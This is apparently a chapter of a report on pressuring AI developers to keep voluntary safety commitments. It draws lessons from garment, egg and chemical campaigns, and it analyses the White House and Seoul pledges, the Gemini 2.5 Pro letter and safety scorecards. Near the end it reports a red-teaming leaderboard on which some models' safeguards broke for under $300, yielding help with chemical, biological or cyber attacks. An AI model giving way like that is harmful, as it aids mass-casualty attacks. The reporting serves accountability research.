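In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,138 garment workers and injuring more than 2,500. It followed years of fires and collapses in factories that brands had audited and certified as compliant. Claeson (2015) counts more than 1,800 dead since 2005. After Rana Plaza, unions persuaded more than 180 brands to sign a legally binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety (Claeson, 2015).

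The Accord was a contract between brands and unions. Three representatives from each side ran it, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Inspectors examined the factories, and the Accord published their reports, naming each factory. By early 2020 they had identified more than 122,000 safety violations, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). A union that thought a brand was violating the contract could take the brand to arbitration and have a court in the brand's home country enforce the decision.

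Repairs went slowly at first. NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* reports that only 2 of the Accord's 1,667 factories had finished every repair on their lists. This measure is strict, since a factory with one repair left counts as unfinished, but the low count also reflects a dispute over who should pay. Factory owners could not or would not cover the whole cost, and the brands were reluctant to share it.

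Two years later, *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) found "sweeping change" in building safety. Anner credits the Accord's design, which gave worker representatives real power and held brands responsible for the effects of their buying practices. Workers made less progress outside the Accord's scope. They registered about 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but the government then began rejecting many more applications.

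Legal force may not have made the difference, since a rival scheme also got factories repaired. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Accord, objecting to its binding terms and open-ended costs, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. After three years, the Alliance had fully repaired 24 factories, more than the Accord. According to a comparison on the LSE blogs, both schemes had independent inspections and robust enforcement of repair plans. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concludes that foreign initiatives improved conditions in many factories, though they were no "panaceas". Perhaps the Alliance worked as hard as it did because the Accord was operating alongside it, or perhaps thorough inspection matters more than legal form.

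The case for a contract is stronger on durability. Publicity about Rana Plaza faded long ago, yet more than 175 companies signed a successor agreement in its first year. In November 2023 brands and unions negotiated another agreement for Bangladesh, which the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes as also legally binding.

### Cage-free eggs, a pledge with a date

Animal-welfare groups have asked food companies worldwide to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated year, and the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, publishes how many have done so. Open Wing Alliance (2023) reported that companies had fulfilled 1,157 of almost 2,500 pledges, including 89 percent of those due by 2022. By August 2025 the rate was 92 percent, covering 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments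 Fulfilled*. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, gives the previous year's rate as 89 percent.

That is a far better record than Nike's suppliers had, but the campaigners compile the figure themselves, and it somewhat overstates their success. It leaves out pledges that are not yet due. As a commenter on Betts' *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) objected, the figure also counts companies instead of hens, so a small café chain that switches counts as much as a supermarket that does not.

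The share of laying hens living outside cages is a better check. In the United States it has risen from 10 percent to about 48 percent in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). Campaigners can't take all the credit, because eleven states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that surges of pledges may also follow legislation, particularly in the European Union, where battery cages have been illegal since 2012. Even so, Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the campaigns, calls them "a major and unusual success story". A later review, Coefficient Giving's *A case study on corporate campaigns for farm animal welfare*, attributes their success to pragmatism and professional organisation, and predicts more difficulty in countries where people are eating more meat each year.

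A pledge is much easier to police when it has a deadline and a yes-or-no test. In January 2025, anyone could ask a restaurant chain whether it had stopped buying eggs from caged hens. Responsible Care did not specify how much chemical companies had to reduce their waste, so there was no standard for judging whether a company had done enough.

### Five conditions, applied to AI developers

Four cases can't prove a theory, but the campaigns that changed companies' conduct had several things in common. The public could see the victims, and customers could stop buying the brand. Compliance added little to the price of the product. Outsiders could inspect the conduct, and a company that broke its commitments suffered for it. Whether these conditions hold for frontier developers depends on what campaigners ask for.

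| Condition | Publishing safety tests | Delaying a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Partly met | Missing |
| A brand that customers can leave | Met | Met |
| Compliance cheap relative to price | Met | Missing |
| Conduct that outsiders can inspect | Partly met | Partly met |
| A sanction for breach | Missing | Missing |

Reporters covering sweatshops could interview an Indonesian machinist, and television crews could film the ruins of Rana Plaza. Some people harmed by AI are just as easy to identify, such as a user who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice, and campaigners can ask what tests the company ran beforehand. But the case for delaying a model usually rests on a catastrophe that has not happened, so there are no victims to interview or film.

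Another problem is that both the Accord and Responsible Care came after mass deaths. A norm that AI developers adopt only after a disaster can't prevent that disaster, and some of the harms campaigners fear would leave no chance to adopt one afterward. Even mass deaths don't guarantee an effective norm. After Bhopal killed thousands, the American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, which did not reduce pollution.

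Harrison and Scorse expect campaigns to be less effective where customers do not recognise the brand, competition is stiffer and profit margins are thin. Frontier AI developers have famous names, and the public can tell them apart, which it could not do with chemical companies. The QuitGPT boycotters could also leave easily. AI developers therefore meet the brand condition, although few consumers pay for their products.

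In 1998, labour accounted for about 4 percent of the price of a $90 Nike shoe, or $3.60. Doubling wages would have added another $3.60 without delaying the shoe's sale. Nike also gained market share during the campaign, with its share of the world footwear market rising by almost half in the 1990s.

Publishing safety tests resembles the wage rise. The company has often run the tests already, so publishing them takes some extra staff time and may cause some embarrassment. A delay has no equivalent in the shoe business, because a developer that loses months to a rival cannot recover them by raising its price a few dollars.

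**Inspection.** Harrison and Scorse borrow a formula from earlier research on the minimum wage that shows how much depends on the chance of getting caught. Let μ be the probability that someone detects a breach, F the penalty, and S the money a company saves by ignoring the rule. If it is caught, it has to comply and pay the penalty as well. It will therefore ignore the rule whenever

(1 − μ)S > μF

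Suppose, hypothetically, that breaking a promise saves a company $10 million if it isn't caught and brings a $50 million penalty if it is. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the company expects to gain $9 million and lose $5 million, so it breaks the promise. With a 20 percent chance, it expects to gain $8 million and lose $10 million, so it keeps the promise. If there is no penalty, the company breaks the promise unless detection is certain, which is roughly what happened under Responsible Care.

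For AI, the value of μ varies greatly with the promise. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a test report or when it released a model, but it is much harder to see whether the report left out an alarming result or whether the company is using an unreleased model internally. Nike's experience suggests that an announced inspection based on the company's documents will not settle these last two questions. An outsider would need to arrive without warning, talk to staff in private and publish findings that name the company.

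**Sanctions.** Unions that signed the Accord could take companies to arbitration. The egg campaigners have no legal power, but they can resume campaigning against any company that misses its deadline. An AI developer that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces a few days of criticism. Most such commitments are made to the public at large, so no other signatory can take the developer to arbitration. A large customer or an organised group of employees could fill that role by writing a safety promise into its contract with the developer, which wouldn't require a new law.

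### Where AI developers are easier to influence

In some respects, frontier developers are easier targets than Nike was. Campaigners can monitor all of them. Nike, by contrast, had about 90 compliance staff for more than 800 factories, and egg campaigners have thousands of food companies to follow.

AI developers also do the sensitive work themselves. Nike had to change the behaviour of factories it did not own, many of which supplied its competitors too, and its first defence was that the workers worked for other companies. A company that trains its own models can't plausibly use that defence, and its management can order a test directly.

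A small industry may also find it easier to protect its common reputation. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share toward it. DuPont was so large that it stood to gain from improving the chemical industry's reputation even if other companies did nothing to help. The leading AI companies are in a similar position, since a disaster at any of them would probably make the public angry at all of them. Each therefore has a reason to care how its rivals behave, though being first to market is still an advantage.

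The greatest difference is that AI researchers can put pressure on their employer themselves, because it would struggle to replace them. An Indonesian machinist earning around 50 cents an hour was easy to replace, so she depended on foreign consumers to press for change. Some workers at Nike's suppliers did have a little bargaining power. Locke and colleagues found that where a factory had invested in training its workers, managers were wary of mistreating them in case they left for a competitor. Workers who had been taught to stop the production line when they saw a defect were also more likely to stand up to abuse. Researchers at a frontier developer have more bargaining power than any of those workers, and they know far better than an outside inspector which tests the company skipped. But objecting to a release may go against a researcher's financial interest if they own shares in the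 company, whereas the machinists were campaigning for their own wages.

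## Asking companies for voluntary commitments

The concession a campaign wins from a company is usually a promise. Egg campaigners could hold companies to their pledges because each pledge had a date and a yes-or-no test. AI companies made their best-known safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, in much looser language. Campaigners had only a small part in asking for those promises, but they have done a lot of the work of holding companies to them.

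### Six questions to ask of a promise

To tell whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment, an outsider needs to know:

1. Who has made the promise?
2. What will they do?
3. What event triggers the duty?
4. By when must they act?
5. What evidence will show that they have acted?
6. What exceptions can they claim?

If the text leaves one of these open, the company can fill the gap later, when it already knows which answer suits it.

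In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This is one of the more specific of their eight promises, but it still leaves a lot unspecified. The table compares the wording in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) with an invented version that outsiders could check.

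| Question | White House commitment | Checkable version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Each company that signed | The same, including any subsidiary that trains models |
| What? | Publish a report on safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks and adversarial tests | Publish the result of every dangerous-capability test, and name each outside tester with the dates of its access |
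| Trigger? | A "significant" public release of a model more powerful than any already on the market | Members of the public can use the model, whatever the company calls the release |
| By when? | No date | The day of release |
| Evidence? | The report | The report, with every earlier version kept beside it |
| Exceptions? | Dangerous capabilities that it would not be "responsible" to disclose | The company may withhold details that would help an attacker, but lists what it withheld and gives it to a named government institute |

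The oddest part of the original wording is that it called for a report only on models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company in second place could have released one model after another without reporting on any of them. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Companies can still dispute whether a model qualifies. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI was arguably right under either version of the White House wording.

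Fewer companies will sign a precise commitment than a vague one, so a government that wants a long list of names at a summit has a reason to accept a vague text. A campaigner who will have to police the promise for years should probably prefer three signatures on a precise commitment to sixteen on a less precise one.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Besides publishing reports, they promised to

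- have their own staff and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming),
- share information about risks with one another and with governments,
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run,
- reward outsiders who report flaws,
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images,
- research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and
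- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are narrower and tougher. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu AI, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute.

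Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It also had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. In Paragraph VIII, each company also committed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models.

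The exceptions are generous. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as chemical companies set their own targets under Responsible Care.

Most requests for voluntary commitments came from governments. The British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The main contribution from outside government was a template for such policies. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework, which came out in September 2023, and published a general proposal the same month,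 according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). METR fits the definition of a norm entrepreneur well because it worked out what a responsible developer should do and persuaded one company to do it, and governments then asked other developers for something similar.

There was already reason to doubt that signing a commitment would be enough. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

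### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. For the promise about trust and safety teams, for example, they checked whether a company identifies such a team and shows that it has resources or authority.

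Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and then the whole team settled the disagreements. The two had agreed only 76 percent of the time, which is low for yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Newspaper readers, who haven't studied the text closely, would find it even harder to judge whether a company has complied.

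The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (A passage in the results gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators.)

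A zero here means that the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so some of the companies that scored zero probably protected their weights but had good reason not to disclose how. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the companies that scored zero could have published something.

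The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no such models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they also have a commercial reason to advertise, but only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The 53 percent is best read as a measure of how much companies had chosen to document.

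Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count, fit what each company does, and come with a public report after about six months. Such a report could also help establish whether signing changed what the companies did, which the paper's scores can't show.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise had a deadline of 10 February 2025, so outsiders could check compliance as soon as it passed. Nine days later, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It also found that every company's risk thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

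METR asks only whether a company has published a framework at all. By then there were twenty signatories, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added further names three days before the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives their status as of December 2025:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
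| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published one. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found that twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, and they point out that five companies from outside China had also failed to. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed domestic commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance, to assess models before release. But a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

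Later in 2024, after the Seoul summit, METR found that only three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed policies of this kind. There were twelve by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) came out, and still twelve nine months later. So the deadline seems to have prompted action from companies that were willing to comply, while the others faced few consequences for missing it. Any further American frameworks will be weaker evidence of the promise's effect, because California law has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

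The documents themselves are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54 percent, compared with a median of about 18 percent. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute's expert panel likewise concluded in December 2025 that practice still fell far short, despite companies' public commitments.

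### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

Campaigning is easier when a company has already made a promise. If it has agreed to publish its safety tests, for example, campaigners only have to show that it hasn't done so, rather than also convince it that it should. The clearest example so far is a campaign against Google DeepMind over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it free to hundreds of millions of users. It published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual summary of them, when the model went into full production. Fortune (2025) found that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model.

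The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* dates these events and matches each to a paragraph of the Seoul commitments. The most useful entry may be for 9 April, when Google did not answer a journalist's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed safety institute) had taken part. Google had promised under paragraph VIII to explain this.

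For its protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June, PauseAI (2025) asked "just that Google honour the promises they've already made", which is much less than the moratorium it ultimately wants. This was shrewd, because publishing a report on time takes Google little effort, and a passer-by who thinks a moratorium is absurd can still agree that companies should keep their word.

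PauseAI's British volunteers then emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by the time it came out on 29 August, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including a former defence secretary and two bishops. The signatories were using their standing as legislators to support a private campaign, not to propose a law.

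The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which governments and independent testers were involved, and when. These changes would fix three of the gaps in the White House promise by clarifying what triggers the duty to report, when reports are due, and what evidence of testing they must include.

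#### What Google replied and what it changed

Google DeepMind said it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It also told TIME, which first reported the letter, that the outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute and a group of experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had given the institute the model only after the public release. This was worse than anything in the letter, and the letter's writers had not known it.

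On a fair reading, Google failed to comply with paragraph VIII for five months. But the paragraph contains no deadline, so Google could say that it complied once it explained who was involved. The case that Google breached paragraph I, on testing before deployment, is weaker, because companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of that paragraph.

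The campaign can't take credit for the safety reports, because Doshi had said in early April that a model card would come, and Google had published a longer report by the end of June, as Nolan notes. It probably did get Google to disclose the names of the testers and the date of the institute's access, which Google had previously refused to give. In its reply, Google didn't define deployment or give a timetable for future reports.

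In July 2026 Hassabis made a proposal that went further than the letter. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would share models with a testing body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a legal condition of selling in the United States. Nothing connects the proposal to the letter, and a proposal for all developers commits Google to less than a timetable of its own would have.

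Still, Google defended itself by arguing that an experimental release did not yet need a report, and later that it was keeping its promises. It never argued that the promises were pointless. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Google disputed how the norm applied but accepted that it was valid.

xAI had done worse than Google. When the letter came out, it had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had also been 22 days late. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is in London. Companies with offices near organised critics will therefore have to answer for their promises more often than others, which is a poor way to allocate scrutiny but hard for volunteers to avoid.

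### Watching for edits

A company can also drop a promise by deleting the page it is on. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, about six weeks after President Biden, who had brokered them, left office. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in response that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

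The exchange took the Midas Project almost no effort, and it produced a new statement from a named executive that the promise was still in force. If nobody had noticed the deletion, Anthropic could later have claimed that the commitment lapsed at that point. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic meant to drop the promise or was only tidying its website, but the reply makes that question less important.

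Safety frameworks need the same attention because companies revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. One of these revisions removed its pause pledge. The Seoul text allows revisions as long as the company explains them, but readers need the old version to judge the explanation, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy.

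### Do companies promise only what they already do?

Sceptics argue that companies sign whatever describes their current behaviour, so a commitment wins them praise from a government without requiring them to change. The White House commitments provide plenty of evidence for this view. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent in Wang and colleagues' study, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. Some of the commitments, such as investing in cybersecurity and looking for uses of AI in medicine, also cover things that technology companies would probably do anyway.

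The Seoul commitments fit the sceptics' account less well. The number of developers with safety frameworks rose from three to twelve. Some of the nine new ones might have written a framework anyway, to keep up with rivals or to prepare for European rules. But the new frameworks clustered around the deadline, and the growth stopped after it passed, so the promise probably contributed to the increase. It is less clear whether the companies also changed how they build and release models.

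Even a promise that describes a company's current practice is worth having. It requires no change when the company signs, but it exposes the company to criticism if it later stops. Google typically published model cards, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Because Google had made a promise, 60 parliamentarians were willing to condemn the delay as a breach of trust.

Companies have so far faced few consequences for abandoning voluntary commitments. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Google received some bad press, but the promises themselves led to no penalties.

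Courts could penalize companies that break their commitments. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million, and New York's will do the same from 2027. States can therefore end up enforcing a commitment that a company wrote for a summit. American consumer-protection law also forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a false claim about safety testing might be grounds for a suit. Both kinds of case require a definite statement, because nobody could prove in court that a company had failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". But a company that expects regulators to scrutinize its framework has a reason to make fewer definite statements in it.

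Even if companies mostly promise what they already do, as sceptics argue, they don't all do the same things. By copying its peers, any of the twelve could score up to 54 percent, while the typical one scores about 18 percent. Campaigners can therefore look through the frameworks for a practice that one developer has already adopted and ask the other eleven to promise it in writing with a date, since none of them could easily claim it was impossible.

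## Grading companies in public

A scorecard is a published grading of companies against a common list of indicators. Campaigners can use one to ask a whole industry at once to copy a rival's best practice, which is faster than asking developers one by one. Because every company is graded on the same indicators, none can make up for a missing safety report by talking about something it does well.

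A scorecard also gives journalists a ranking, which is much easier to write about than safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) prompted a TIME article on which AI companies were safest and a Tom's Guide headline beginning "Meta gets an F". An employee who wants more testing can use a scorecard to show a manager that a competitor already does it, which is harder to dismiss than one person's opinion. Business customers may look at the grades too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends them for judging how a supplier governs itself, but not for ranking products.

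In the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, had told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It is hard to apply reputational pressure without shaming companies, since the pressure works by making a low grade embarrassing.

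### What the 2026 index measured

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

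| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
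| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs on its models and whether outsiders take part. The current harms domain combines benchmark results with a company's record on privacy, safety incidents and military work. Existential safety, the weakest domain, concerns plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for this. They gave those companies higher grades mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

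The gap after third place is large, with Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. The four companies that scored lowest on risk assessment gave reviewers little or nothing to read.

### From six letters to one number

The institute converts letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Anyone can try to reproduce Anthropic's overall score from its published letters:

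(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. Weighting can't explain the gap. Reviewers may weight the indicators within a domain however they like, but the domain grade already reflects those choices, and the six domains count equally.

The cause is that the institute calculates the overall score from exact domain averages but rounds each one down to a letter grade for print. The same rounding is visible in the overall grades, where Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ despite being very close to a B-, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F although a D- starts at 0.7. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), printed exact domain averages as well as letter grades, and a 2.67 in risk assessment also became a C+ there.

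Given Anthropic's six letter grades, its true average could have been anything from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The same calculation gives a result that is too low for all nine companies, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. Hidden weights would probably have made some of the results too high instead.

Rounding down can make a trivial change look like a demotion. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which changed its grade from a C+ to a C and added a downward arrow, though one sentence of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them choosing a C instead of a B would lower the overall score by 0.03, as much as OpenAI's score fell.

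Weighting domains equally can also make an indicator count for more because its domain has fewer of them. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer treats the indicators within a domain alike, each existential safety indicator counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for 1/60. A company's technical safety research therefore counts two and a half times as much as its record of reporting serious incidents to governments. Perhaps it should, but the ratio depends on how many indicators are in each domain.

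### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published two editions of its *AI Safety Index* between the first and the latest, in July and December 2025.

| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
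| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey responses | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The top three companies improved through 2025 and then stopped. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, only Meta scored higher in the later one.

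Comparisons over time are shaky because the institute kept changing what it measured and who did the grading. In 2026 it added indicators on safety incidents and military use, two subjects on which few AI companies do well. Two reviewers left and one joined. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, swings that are hard to explain by anything DeepSeek did. In July 2025 the institute had acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", since Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves when the state already does. That December, reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for practices that domestic rules required. A large gap between two companies in one edition is therefore better evidence than a small change in one company's score between editions.

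Survey participation is easier to track. The institute sent out 85 questions for the first edition, and only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. OpenAI declined to support the project, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to documents they had already published. For companies that did not engage, the institute lowered the transparency grade by one step, for example from a C to a C-. It cut the next survey to 34 questions, and OpenAI answered it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first took part in December 2025. Meta joined in 2026, when xAI failed to respond for the first time. Each of the five American companies has now taken part at least once.

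No winter 2026 edition had appeared by 2 December, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition. Both earlier winter editions came out in December.

### Other scorecards, other rankings

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, measures only disclosure. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. In principle, a developer could score well by describing in detail a model it had hardly tested for safety.

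The average Stanford score fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, although the researchers had revised the indicators. IBM came first with 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the institute ranked highest, finished in the middle. The two rankings differ largely because Stanford gives many points for openness about training data, which the institute does not score. The institute's first edition used the Stanford result as one of its indicators, but later editions dropped it.

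SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It asks how a company identifies risks, what thresholds it sets, how it would respond when a model crosses one, and who has authority to act. In July 2025 the institute used SaferAI's assessment for its safety frameworks domain. For the 2026 edition it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left the grading to its own panel.

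This switch lets readers compare judgements of similar material. SaferAI's 2025 ratings gave Meta 22 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The institute's December 2025 edition gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta a D+. Google had revised its framework between the two assessments, so the graders may disagree less than it appears. Still, Google's rank depends a good deal on who is grading.

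Scorecards can also stop being updated, and a company that expects no further edition has little reason to improve its grade. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch, his detailed comparison of developers' safety practices, in September 2025.

Two newer trackers test the models themselves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break the safeguards on each of four models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Someone who read only the institute's grades would expect Google's safeguards to be nearly as good as OpenAI's and far better than xAI's.

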